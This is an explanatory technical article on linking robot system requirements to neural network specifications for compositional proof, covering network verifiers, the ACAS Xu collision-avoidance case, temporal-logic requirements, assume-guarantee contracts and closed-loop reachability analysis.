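# Linking system-level robot requirements to neural network specifications for compositional proof

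## What a network verifier proves and what a robot must satisfy

Compositional verification means proving something about each component of a system, then proving that the components together do what the system must do. A neural network verifier proves statements about one trained network, such as a bound on its outputs over a range of inputs. A robot's requirements concern the whole machine. For example, a car must never leave the road, or a drone must never come within 500 feet of another aircraft. For a robot that contains a neural network, the engineer has to find a statement about the network that a verifier can prove and that, given a model of everything else, implies the requirement.

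### The robot as a loop

A learning-enabled robot typically has sensors, a perception network, a controller and a plant, which is the physical machine. The sensors produce raw data, usually images. The perception network uses this data to estimate the state, such as the distance to the car in front. The controller maps that estimate to a command, which the plant carries out. The controller may be ordinary code or a second network, and in some robots it is the only network.

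*Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) uses automatic emergency braking as an example. A deep network detects obstacles in camera images, and the controller decides whether to brake. That decision affects the vehicle's speed, and therefore the distance to the obstacle in the next image. This is a closed loop, in which the controller, plant (here, the vehicle) and sensors run together and each output affects later inputs. An open-loop analysis feeds inputs to the network alone and examines its outputs.

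### The verifier's query

Most work on verification concerns feed-forward networks, in which numbers pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies an activation function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small example with three hidden nodes, whose output is

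y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

This works out as the larger of x₁ and x₂. For most trained networks, nobody can read off such a description from the weights.

Write f for the function that a network computes. The user of a verifier supplies a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs, usually as linear inequalities, and the verifier tries to decide whether

for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

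The verifier returns a proof or a counterexample (an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q), or it runs out of time. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, count more than a dozen such tools, including Marabou, αβ-CROWN and PyRAT.

One way to answer the query is to search for a counterexample and show that none exists. In Bollig's network, let P be the condition that both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let Q be the condition that the output is at most 1. The tool writes the network as a set of equations, adds P and the opposite of Q (y > 1), and checks whether the combined constraints have a solution. Without the ReLUs, this would be a linear programming problem, which the standard simplex method solves quickly. Each ReLU adds two cases, active (the value passes through) and inactive (the output is zero).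 The input bounds rule out some of these cases immediately. Since x₂ is never negative here, the second node is active and the third contributes nothing. The tool then checks both cases for the first node. If x₁ ≥ x₂ then y = x₁, and otherwise y = x₂. Neither can exceed 1, so the property holds.

A network with n ReLUs can require up to 2ⁿ such cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved the problem NP-complete, so every known complete method can take exponential time on the worst inputs. The paper's tool, also named Reluplex, extends simplex by letting a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU constraint. It repairs these violations during the search and splits only on the ReLUs that are repeatedly violated. On the networks studied, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often fixed all the others.

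Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other query. A network f is locally robust at an input x̂ if small changes to x̂ do not change the output by more than a stated amount. For small constants ε and δ, this means that ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ. For a classifier, the usual requirement is that the label stay the same. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to measure how far this held around five inputs of one network. At one input, the network kept its answer under every perturbation of up to 0.025 but changed it under some perturbation of up to 0.05.

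### Requirements on trajectories

The braking requirement has a different form, which Seshia writes in temporal logic as G(dist(ego vehicle, object) > Δ). G means "at all times", so the formula requires the distance between the car and the object to always exceed Δ. Seshia points out that the network's inputs and outputs do not appear in it. The formula describes trajectories, the sequences of states the robot passes through, and a single evaluation of the network is only one event along a trajectory.

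A toy example shows that a network can be perfectly robust and still let the robot violate its requirement. A cart stands on a line at position x, in metres. Once a second, a network takes x as input and outputs a displacement f(x), and a gust adds a displacement d of at most 0.5 m in either direction, so the next position is x + f(x) + d. The cart starts at 0 and must always stay within 2 m of that point. Suppose the network outputs 0 for every input. It is then as robust as a network can be, because no perturbation of the input changes its output. But a steady gust of 0.5 m per step in one direction moves the cart to 2.5 m by the fifth step, which is outside the 2 m limit.

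Because of feedback, a robust network does not guarantee that the robot meets its requirements. A verifier's query treats each input as independent of the network's earlier outputs, but in the loop those outputs partly determine the input. An error that would be harmless in one evaluation can push the robot in the same direction every time. Large errors can also be harmless, depending on what the robot does next. Seshia shows misclassifications by the image network in a car's braking system and marks one as of no concern and another as a real hazard, because of what the car does after each.

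The query also covers only one time step, whereas a requirement that something "never" happens covers infinitely many. This gap is usually closed with an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains the start, contains no unsafe state, and cannot be left in one step. Such a set guarantees safety for all future time, because each step begins and ends inside it. But proving that the robot cannot leave the set in one step requires the dynamics of the plant, which are not part of P, Q or f.

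The choice of P also matters. Suppose that a verifier has proved, for every x between −1 and 1, that the cart's network comes within 1 m of the command that would return it to the centre: |f(x) + x| ≤ 1. The next position can still be as far out as 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 m, which the proof does not cover, so the guarantee holds for only one step. P can also be too large and require good behaviour in states that the robot never reaches. With images, the mismatch is hard even to describe. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the inputs a network meets in operation are usually a small part of its input space with no precise mathematical definition, so specifications commonly approximate them by small regions around the training examples. The inputs along a robot's trajectory may fall outside those regions.

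### The ACAS Xu networks, 2017 and 2022

The best-known example of this gap is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tells the aircraft carrying it (the ownship) how to turn away from an intruder. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Because certified avionics hardware has limited memory, researchers explored compressing the table into 45 networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which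 of the 45 networks runs.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten input-output properties of this early prototype. Some properties apply to many networks and others to only one, giving 171 network-property pairs. Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and timed out on 5. Of the 36 violations, 35 were of the same property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The other violation was a real discrepancy with the lookup table, to be fixed by retraining. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which its developers acknowledged falls short of a strict guarantee. It was still a large advance for networks of this size, and the properties became a standard benchmark.

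Property 3 illustrates the gap between verifying a network and showing that the aircraft is safe. It requires that the network not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, with the ownship flying at 980 ft/s or more and the intruder at 960 ft/s or more. All 42 networks tested passed. But the aircraft are closing at about 1,940 ft/s or more. If they are at the same altitude, they come within 500 ft of each other in under 0.7 seconds, and a strong turn changes the ownship's heading by only about 2 degrees in that time, so no advisory would help. Katz and colleagues left to future work the question of whether following the advisories avoids collisions.

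Five years later, Bak and Tran (2022) took up that question in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They analysed the closed loop under assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Each encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, outside the system's range. An encounter is unsafe if the aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, known in aviation as a near mid-air collision.

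Their method runs backwards. They divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 cells and computed, second by second, which earlier states could have led into each cell under the advisories the networks would have issued. To make this finite they rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the network, so each step needed only a list of network evaluations. When a backward path reached a legitimate starting state, they replayed the encounter on the original networks without rounding. The search usually took less than a minute to find an unsafe case, and the original networks failed the replay as well. Bak and Tran published four encounters in full:

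| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing paths, same altitude | 140 | 1,113 | The networks command a turn as soon as the intruder is in range; the aircraft still pass within 309 ft |
| Tail chase, same altitude | 114 | 1,100 | The ownship is clear of the intruder's path and the advisories turn it back in; 254 ft |
| Changing vertical separation | 964 | 1,198 | Right turns continue to the end; 499 ft when vertical separation runs out |
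| Slow intruder, same altitude | 111 | 390 | A weak left turn becomes a strong right turn seconds before the near-collision |

The tail chase is the most troubling. The intruder starts about 61,500 ft behind the ownship, flying almost ten times as fast. Based on their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 ft apart if both had held course. But at a distance of about 54,500 ft, the network in use advises a weak right turn. The advisories remain weak or strong right turns for the rest of the encounter, turning the ownship nearly 90 degrees into the intruder's path. No state along the way falls within the input set of any of the ten properties from 2017, which mostly require other speeds or relative headings, so all ten could hold without changing this encounter.

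In the slow-intruder case, the advisory switches when the intruder's bearing wraps from −180 to 180 degrees. The physical situation hardly changes at that moment, but one of the network's inputs jumps from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the near-collision.

They also proved the loop safe when the ownship's speed is restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof applies to the version with rounded inputs and does not carry over to the original networks. Random simulation would have been a poor substitute for the backward search. Among equal-altitude encounters drawn uniformly from the operating range, about 17 in every 1.5 million were unsafe, and with vertical separation changing, the average was 0.07 in every 1.5 million. In 150 million equal-altitude simulations, no unsafe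 case had an ownship faster than about 452 ft/s, whereas the backward search found one at 882 ft/s.

### Splitting the proof in two

The 2017 properties came from what engineers expected good advice to look like. A compositional proof works in the other direction, from the system requirement to a property of the network. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, state the idea in a form that fits most of the methods in this field. They write the robot as W(S(N)). N is the trained network. S is the conventional software around it, which prepares its inputs and acts on its outputs. W is a model of the physical world: the plant, the disturbances and the sensor noise. W(S(N)) is therefore the whole closed loop, and Φ is the requirement on its trajectories. The task is to find a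 component specification ψ, a condition on the network alone, such that both of these hold:

1. ψ(N)
2. for every f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f)))

Here f stands for any function with the same kinds of input and output as the network, whether or not anyone could train it. The first statement is the network proof, which a verifier can supply if ψ has the form of a query with a P and a Q. The second is the system proof, which a person can build with the help of an interactive theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof. Together the two statements imply Φ(W(S(N))), because the second holds for every f, including N, and N satisfies ψ by the first.

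The system proof handles all reasoning about time and physics. The network's weights appear only in the network proof, so a team that retrains its network has to repeat that proof but can keep the system proof. This division depends on ψ meaning the same thing in both proofs, which takes care to ensure because requirements are stated in metres and seconds while a network receives scaled numbers. This difference is known as the embedding gap.

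The scheme also shows exactly what went wrong with ACAS Xu. Let ψ be the conjunction of everything that Reluplex proved in 2017. Assuming Reluplex's results are correct, the networks satisfy ψ, but the closed loop still reaches a near mid-air collision. The second statement is therefore false for this ψ, and further work on the network proof could not have made it true.

Choosing ψ is the hard part, as the cart shows. If ψ has the form "for every x between −2 and 2, |f(x) + x| ≤ c", where c is the error allowed in the command, then any network that satisfies it keeps the cart's next position within c + 0.5 m of the centre. With c = 1.5, the cart can never leave the 2 m zone, so the system proof succeeds. With c = 2, the proof fails, because a function that overshoots by 2 m satisfies ψ and a gust can then put the cart at 2.5 m. It fails even if the actual network is much more accurate, because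 the proof has to cover every f that ψ admits.

At the other extreme, c = 0 makes the system proof easy but admits only the exact function f(x) = −x, which a network trained on examples will almost never match at every point. Between these extremes, a larger c makes the network easier to train but the system proof harder. Sometimes no choice of ψ helps. If the gusts reached 2.1 m, for example, no command could keep the cart inside.

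Real systems seldom have a single parameter to adjust. Daggitt and colleagues study a simulated car in a crosswind. There, ψ is still one inequality, relating the network's output to two sensor readings, but finding an inequality that suffices requires a proof about the car's motion. Specifications for perception networks are harder still to write. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, consider a car that must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. The braking half of the proof is easy to state, since it says only that the car stops in time if the network reports red. The proof also requires the network to report red whenever the light is red, but nobody can write "the light is red" as a formula over pixels.

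They use a weaker specification. They group the training images into clusters with the same label and ask a verifier to prove that the network assigns that label throughout a region around each cluster. The guarantee covers only images inside a proved region, so they propose a monitor that triggers a fail-safe action for the rest. They say that finding suitable assumptions and guarantees is the main challenge of this style of proof and is typically a difficult manual process.

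## Writing the system requirement and choosing the interface

The manual work starts with the system requirement, which is usually first written in English. "The robot shall stop before obstacles" can't be proved as written, because it doesn't specify how far from an obstacle the robot must stop, or at what speeds, on what floors and in which modes the requirement applies. An engineer has to settle these points, turn the sentence into a formula, and decide where the network ends and the rest of the robot begins.

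### From a hazard to a formula

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the usual order of work in safety engineering: identify the hazards, assess their likelihood and consequences, develop a mitigation for each, and then write the safety requirements. For example, suppose a warehouse robot with a forward-facing camera drives along an aisle at up to 2 m/s. The hazard is a collision with a pallet left in the aisle, and the mitigation is automatic braking. The engineer also lists the operating conditions under which the requirement must hold, in this case a dry concrete floor, working lights and a stationary pallet. A requirement that the robot stop before the pallet must also specify a distance, say 0.5 m.

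FRET, an open-source NASA tool, accepts requirements in a restricted English called FRETish. Mavridou, in *Capturing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*, describes the fields of a FRETish sentence: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. The scope and the condition are optional. The warehouse requirement becomes:

> In autonomous mode the robot shall always satisfy distance >= 0.5

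"In autonomous mode" is the scope, the part of the run in which the requirement applies. The requirement has no condition, and its timing is "always". Other timing options include "immediately", "eventually", "until" and "within" a number of time steps (ticks).

FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic over trajectories with one state per time step. Four operators do most of the work:

| Operator | Holds at step t if |
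|---|---|
| X φ (next) | φ holds at step t + 1 |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds at step t or some later step |
| G φ (always) | φ holds at step t and every later step |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at step t or some later step, and φ holds at every step from t until then |

The warehouse requirement is G(autonomous → distance ≥ 0.5), where the arrow means "implies". Formulas can also combine operators. For example, G F φ means φ holds infinitely often.

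F sets no deadline, so a robot that stops only after hitting the pallet still satisfies F(speed = 0). Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time intervals to the operators and lets formulas compare real-valued signals. In STL, F[0, 1.1](speed = 0) requires a stop within 1.1 seconds. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) uses STL for a network of water tanks. Its formula F[0, 200] G[0, 100](h ≥ −4) requires the level h to stay at or above −4 for 100 seconds, starting at some time in the first 200 seconds. STL also gives each run a robustness degree, the margin by which the run satisfies a formula. If the warehouse robot never comes closer than 0.7 m, it satisfies its 0.5 m requirement with a margin of 0.2 m.

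A formalized requirement can still differ from what its writers intended. Mavridou works through a requirement that an aircraft autopilot set its roll reference to 30 degrees if the roll angle exceeds 30 degrees when roll hold mode engages. Her first attempt makes "large roll angle at engagement" the condition and "always" the timing. In FRETish, a condition triggers when it becomes true, and "always" then covers every later step, so the reference would have to stay at 30 degrees for the rest of the run. The final version moves roll hold mode into the scope and uses "immediately", which constrains only the moment of engagement. It also takes the absolute value of the roll angle, so a roll of −40 degrees sets the reference to +30. The English sentence does not settle whether that is right, so somebody has to ask its writers.

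In *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements*, Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022) gave FRETish a mathematical semantics and proved, in the interactive theorem prover PVS, that the formulas FRET generates are equivalent to the FRETish sentences. The proof does not cover whether a sentence expresses what the engineer meant, which is still a matter of judgement.

FRET also checks realizability, which is whether any implementation could meet all the requirements at once. In one of Mavridou's examples, an autopilot must go from its TRANSITION state to STANDBY when the pilot is in control, and from TRANSITION to NOMINAL when the system is supported and the sensor data are good. If all these conditions hold at once, no next state satisfies both requirements. For this check, the engineer makes a first decision about interfaces by labelling each variable as an input, which the component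 monitors, or an output, which it controls. FRET then exports the formulas to model checkers for Simulink models and Lustre programs, and to a tool that generates runtime monitors for C code. Mavridou lists no neural network verifier among the targets, so the engineer must still derive a network query from the system formula.

### What the sentence leaves out

No robot satisfies G(autonomous → distance ≥ 0.5) in all circumstances, since someone could always push a pallet into its side. A proof can therefore show only that the requirement holds under stated assumptions, and each assumption needs a numerical value.

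Suppose the camera network estimates the distance to the pallet every 0.1 seconds, and the robot brakes to a standstill as soon as an estimate is at or below a threshold b. In the worst case, the estimate is just above b but the pallet is 0.5 m closer than estimated, so the robot drives on until the next sample. The distances add up as follows.

| Assumption | Bound | Distance used up |
|---|---|---|
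| Sensor error | Estimate within 0.5 m of the true distance | 0.5 m |
| Sampling | One estimate every 0.1 s, at up to 2 m/s | 0.2 m |
| Actuation delay | Brakes act within 0.1 s | 0.2 m |
| Disturbance from the floor | Deceleration of at least 2 m/s² | 1.0 m |
| Initial state | At least 5 m from the pallet | none |

The first four rows add up to 1.9 m. With the required clearance of 0.5 m, the threshold has to be at least 2.4 m. If the floor is wet and the robot decelerates at only 1 m/s², braking alone takes 2 m, so the robot can hit the pallet if the threshold stays the same.

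The requirement covers autonomous mode, so the 5 m condition on the initial state must hold each time the robot enters that mode, not only when someone switches the robot on. If an operator selects autonomous mode while the robot is moving at full speed 1 m from a pallet, the condition is false and the proof does not apply.

Bounds also have to match the hardware. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe how engineers formalised 20 requirements in FRET for a robot arm for removing space debris. In tests on a physical testbed, some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation did not match what the hardware could do.

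### Where to separate the network from the rest

The interface is the set of variables at which the engineer separates the network from the rest of the system. If the warehouse robot has both a perception network and a controller network, the engineer has two obvious choices of interface.

| | Cut around the controller network | Cut around the perception network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Estimated distance and speed | All the pixels of an image |
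| Component specification | For every estimate from 0 to 2.4 m and every speed from 0 to 2 m/s, the output is "brake" | For every image of a pallet at distance d under the operating conditions, the output is within 0.5 m of d |
| Network proof | A verifier can cover every input in the range | A verifier can cover only image sets that someone has defined formally, such as small regions around recorded images |
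| System proof | Possible, given a bound on the sensor error | Possible, given the same bound |

The controller cut gives the stronger proof because its inputs are a few physical quantities with known ranges. A verifier can check every combination of their values, including those no test would have tried. But the proof assumes the 0.5 m error bound and does not show that the camera network meets it.

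The perception cut puts the error bound in the network's specification, where it belongs, but the condition on the inputs then has the same difficulty as "the light is red". In their literature survey, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) report the view that "pedestrian" is an inherently unspecifiable concept. Human labels do not resolve this difficulty either. In an experiment that they cite, people who labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, agreed with their earlier labels only 81% of the time on average.

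One response is to treat the training data as the specification. The National Academies take this view, in which a learned component's training examples replace the written functional specification of a conventional component. This helps engineers decide how much data to collect and how varied it should be. It does not help with a proof, because a list of examples does not determine the correct output for an image outside the list. The National Academies accept that such a specification is always incomplete and that safety rests on an assumption of smoothness between examples.

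It is often better to choose an interface variable that an instrument can measure. A laser rangefinder, for example, can check a distance estimate to within centimetres. The output condition is then precise, and engineers can test it even though they cannot prove it for all images. Shahbeigi and Hawkins also discuss partial specifications, which define only some of the required behaviour, with runtime monitoring to cover part of the rest.

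Real systems can be cut at more than two places. The National Academies show a typical self-driving car with eight vision components, whose outputs go to data fusion and localisation modules. Cutting after fusion gives a short interface, perhaps one estimated position with an error bound, but the component to verify then contains eight networks and conventional code, which no single verifier query covers. Cutting around each network gives eight smaller specifications, and the system proof then has to cover the fusion code. If one network maps images directly to commands, there is no intermediate variable to cut at, so the specification has to relate pixels to safe commands.

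For most robots with both a perception network and a controller network, it makes sense to choose the physical estimate passed between them as the interface and write both specifications in terms of it. The controller network's specification is then proved in full, while the perception network's is an error bound supported by whatever evidence is available.

### Contracts

An assume-guarantee contract records what each side of a cut may rely on. Let M be the set of all conceivable behaviours of the system, where a behaviour is a complete record of every variable over time. Kanno and colleagues define a contract as a pair (A, G) of subsets of M, where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. A component meets the contract if all its behaviours in A are also in G. The contract places no requirement on behaviours outside A, so adding them all to G gives an equivalent contract. This is the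 saturated form, which the definitions below use.

Contract (A₂, G₂) **refines** (A₁, G₁) if A₂ contains A₁ and G₂ lies within G₁. The refining contract assumes no more and guarantees no less than the original, so a component that meets it can replace any component built to the original.

**Composition.** Two components together have the contract with

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (M \ G).

The composition's guarantee, G, is the conjunction of the two components' guarantees. Its assumption includes all behaviours in which both components' assumptions hold, plus all behaviours outside G. Including the behaviours outside G lets one component's guarantee discharge the other's assumption.

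In the warehouse, the perception contract assumes that the lights are on and the pallet is at most 10 m away, and guarantees an estimate within 0.5 m of the true distance. The braking contract covers the rule, the brakes and the wheels. It assumes an estimate within 0.5 m, a speed of at most 2 m/s, a deceleration of at least 2 m/s² and a starting distance of at least 5 m. It guarantees that the robot always stays at least 0.5 m from the pallet.

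Any behaviour that satisfies all of these assumptions, except perhaps the one about the estimate, is in A. If the estimate is within 0.5 m throughout, both components' assumptions hold, so the behaviour is in A₁ ∩ A₂. If it is not, the perception network has violated its guarantee while its own assumption held, so the behaviour lies outside G. The assumption about the estimate is therefore not needed in the contract for the whole robot. That contract assumes that the lights are on, the pallet is between 5 and 10 m away at the start, and speed and deceleration stay within bounds, and it guarantees that the robot is never closer than 0.5 m to the pallet.

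The 10 m limit came from the camera and is now a condition on the whole robot, although large errors at long range do no harm here. The system proof needs only a much weaker assumption, that the estimate is at most 2.4 m whenever the true distance is at most 1.9 m. This is the weakest assumption that suffices for this rule, and a later section derives such conditions systematically.

Refinement determines which replacement networks are acceptable. A new network that is accurate to 0.3 m at distances up to 12 m refines the perception contract, so the team can install it without changing the system proof. A network that is accurate to 0.2 m but only up to 8 m does not refine the contract, even though its error is smaller, because its guarantee depends on a stronger assumption about distance. With an error of 0.6 m, the braking threshold would have to rise to 2.5 m.

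In these terms, the network proof shows that the trained network meets its contract. The system proof then shows that this contract, composed with the other components' contracts, refines the robot's contract.

### Circular assumptions

Suppose fast motion blurs the camera images, so the perception network is accurate to 0.5 m only if the speed is at most 2 m/s. Suppose also that the controller chooses the speed from the network's estimate, and keeps it to 2 m/s only if the estimate is accurate to 0.5 m. Each guarantee assumes the other, so the two by themselves don't prove that either holds.

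Both guarantees may fail even when both components meet their contracts. The definitions so far allow a run in which, at every step, the robot travels at 3 m/s and the estimate is wrong by 2 m. Both assumptions are false throughout this run, so both components meet their contracts, although neither guarantee holds.

One remedy, which Kanno and colleagues describe and which goes back to work by Abadi and Lamport in 1995, is to require each component to keep its guarantee for one step longer than its assumption has held. In the warehouse loop, only the controller needs this property. Suppose the speed is at most 2 m/s at the start, the accuracy of each estimate depends only on the speed at that step, and the controller uses the estimate to set the speed for the next step. Then the first estimate is accurate, so the next speed is within the limit, so the next estimate is accurate, and so on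 at every step. The bad run is impossible because one component would have to break its guarantee first, and its assumption would still have held at that point. The inductive invariant for the cart works in the same way.

The other remedy is structural. Draw an arrow from one component to another if the first is physically able to violate what the second assumes about it. Kanno and colleagues prove that a set of local contracts of the kind they study is a correct decomposition of the system requirement exactly when two conditions hold:

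1. Each component's guarantee implies everything that the others assume about it.
2. The arrows form no cycle.

Earlier work had shown that these conditions are sufficient. The new result is that they are also necessary if the argument assumes nothing about the controllers beyond the contracts. A robot with feedback can still meet them, because an arrow exists only where a violation is possible. For example, if the engineer fits a governor that physically limits the motor to 2 m/s, the controller can no longer violate the camera's assumption, so one arrow disappears and the cycle is broken. Adding hardware is sometimes an easier way to fix a circular proof than adding more mathematics.

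Grouping components also removes arrows, but planning then takes longer. In a simulation with 12 tank controllers, planning for each one separately took at most 0.34 seconds, but some of the controllers could not guarantee their requirements. Planning for all 12 together succeeded in 162 seconds, and planning for four well-chosen groups succeeded in 5.4 seconds.

The method is limited for perception because it starts from a requirement that is already a conjunction of local formulas, each about one component's own behaviour, such as a level for each tank. "The robot never comes within 0.5 m of a pallet" can't be divided this way because no part of it concerns the camera network alone. An engineer would still have to choose the 0.5 m error bound. The method's controller design also requires linear dynamics and a fixed time horizon.

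### Computing contracts

Composing contracts by hand becomes unreliable as the number of variables grows. Narter, Zhao and Incer (*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, 2026) automate composition for GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic. Each assumption or guarantee in this fragment consists of an initial condition, conditions that always hold and conditions that hold infinitely often. Their procedure, built into the tool Pacti, eliminates the internal variables and returns a contract over the externally visible ones.

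Their example is an emergency-braking system with illustrative numbers. A supervisor reads the obstacle distance d, in metres, and issues a speed command u, in m/s. One second later, the vehicle's speed is within 0.5 m/s of u. The target contract requires that speed to be at most d − 1, so that the car would stay at least 1 m short of the obstacle over the next second. Given the target and the vehicle, Pacti computes the quotient, which is the contract that the missing supervisor must meet. Since the vehicle may go 0.5 m/s faster than commanded, the result includes

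u ≤ d − 1.5.

If a controller network replaced the supervisor, a verifier could check this inequality directly. The quotient also requires that, infinitely often, the way is clear and u ≥ 2, which is not a condition on a single evaluation of the network. The stronger condition that u ≥ 2 whenever the way is clear would suffice, because the environment contract already assumes that the way is clear infinitely often.

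Composing the contracts exposed a conflict that is not stated in either one. The supervisor treats the way as clear beyond 15 m and may then command a speed as low as d/10, so at 16 m it may command 1.6 m/s. The vehicle contract assumes a commanded speed of at least 2 m/s in moving mode. Pacti resolves the conflict by adding an assumption that the way is clear only at 20 m or more. Together with the 15 m rule, this excludes every distance between 15 and 20 m. A real car closing on a stationary obstacle cannot skip that band, because the contracts allow it at most 4.5 m/s at 20 m and samples are one second apart. The computed contract is logically correct, but an engineer should treat the new assumption as a sign of a defect in the component contracts and repair them.

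Narter and colleagues proved that their results are sound, meaning that any error is on the cautious side, but the results are often inexact. In tests on random problems with a nontrivial answer, the procedure that strengthens conditions gave the exact answer in 35% of cases, and the one that weakens them did so in 79%. Running time rises steeply with the number of variables to eliminate. On one family of problems with true-or-false variables, it rose from 0.06 seconds for two variables to 27 seconds for six and over 10 minutes for eight. The braking example took under a second, but none of its components is a neural network. The tool also works only with contracts already written as formulas, so it cannot supply the missing definition of a correct image.

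### Tracing requirements to learned components

Few projects produce a formal contract for a learned component. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found little work that systematically derives safety requirements for machine-learning components or traceably links them to the system's requirements. They examined two assurance frameworks, SACE for whole autonomous systems and AMLAS for their machine-learning components, and concluded that neither gives detailed guidance on how to structure such requirements, evaluate them or demonstrate their traceability. Hawkins helped write both frameworks, which makes the criticism more credible.

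Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only underdeveloped proposals for traceability. One connects six kinds of model through a matrix that shows which elements are related but not why. Another replaces low-level requirements with training sets, network architectures and learning configurations. Retraining makes traceability harder, because the network's behaviour moves away from what the team originally traced. They suggest using satisfaction arguments, which explain why meeting the lower-level requirements is enough to meet the higher-level one. A system proof is a satisfaction argument that a machine can check and that still holds after retraining.

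Farrell and colleagues reach a similar verdict from a 2024 workshop with 30 participants, writing that integrating the results of neural network analysis into system-level guarantees "remains an open problem". They list neural network verification as a technique in only one of their 11 case studies, an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Their report collects expert opinion and is not a systematic review, and complete proofs exist for small systems such as the crosswind car. It is fair to call the problem open for robots of industrial size, particularly those that rely on cameras.

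The report recommends machine-checkable contracts for robot software components, including learned ones, and traceability from each hazard to the mechanism that controls it. It also describes an approach in which every subsystem has an assumption and a guarantee in first-order logic, and engineers verify each subsystem with the technique that suits it best. Farrell and colleagues still consider it an open question whether the different techniques all verify the same property.

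## Deciding whether to split the proof or analyse the whole loop

A split proof requires someone to find the network's specification ψ, a step that closed-loop reachability analysis avoids. A tool takes the trained network, a model of the plant and a set of starting states, and computes a set that contains every state the robot can reach up to a time limit. If that set contains no unsafe state, the requirement holds up to that limit. Most tools work forwards in time, but Bak and Tran's whole-loop analysis of ACAS Xu searched backwards.

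### One cycle of the analysis

Most of these tools assume that the network reads the state at fixed intervals and that its command stays constant in between. For each control period, the tool does the following:

1. It encloses the current states in a set that a computer can store, such as a box with one interval per state variable.
2. It bounds the network's outputs over that set, using the same techniques as a neural network verifier.
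3. It computes a set containing every state that the plant can reach during the period, from any of those states and under any command within the bounds.
4. It tests whether this set overlaps the unsafe states. If not, the states at the end of the period become the new current set, and the cycle repeats.

The computed set is an over-approximation, so it contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. If it does not overlap the unsafe states, the robot is safe up to the time limit. An overlap is inconclusive because the overlapping states may be unreachable. In that case, the tool returns "unknown" or tries again with more precision.

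To show that a requirement fails, a tool must find an actual run that violates it. This search is called falsification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) notes that falsification guarantees nothing if it finds no violation. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, starts with random simulations. If one violates the requirement, CORA confirms that run with reachability analysis, because simulation alone is not sound.

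### How the enclosure grows

If the cart from the first section faces no gusts and its network computes exactly f(x) = −0.5x, the cart halves its distance from the centre every second. If it starts within 1 m of the centre, it therefore stays within the 2 m limit.

A tool that stores only intervals cannot prove this. For positions between −1 and 1, it computes commands between −0.5 and 0.5, and adding the two intervals gives −1.5 to 1.5. The intervals don't record which command goes with which position, so the result includes the case where a cart at 1 m receives the command meant for a cart at −1 m.

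| Step | True distance from centre, at most | Computed bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 2.25 m |
| 3 | 0.125 m | 3.375 m |

At step 2, the computed set crosses the 2 m limit and the answer becomes "unknown". The ratio of the computed bound to the true bound triples at every step.

One remedy is to split the starting set and analyse each piece separately. With ten pieces, each 0.2 m wide, the proof lasts until step 7 instead of step 1. Each piece still grows by half at every step, so ten times the work gains only six steps. With four state variables, cutting each range into ten would produce 10,000 pieces.

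A better remedy is to track how the command depends on the position. Suppose the real network's output differs from −0.5x by at most 0.1 m for every x between −1 and 1, and the tool stores that output as −0.5x ± 0.1. The next position is 0.5x ± 0.1, so the computed bound falls from 1 m to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 m, and levels off at 0.2 m. The computed set lies inside the starting set after one step, so the starting set is an inductive invariant and the proof covers all future time.

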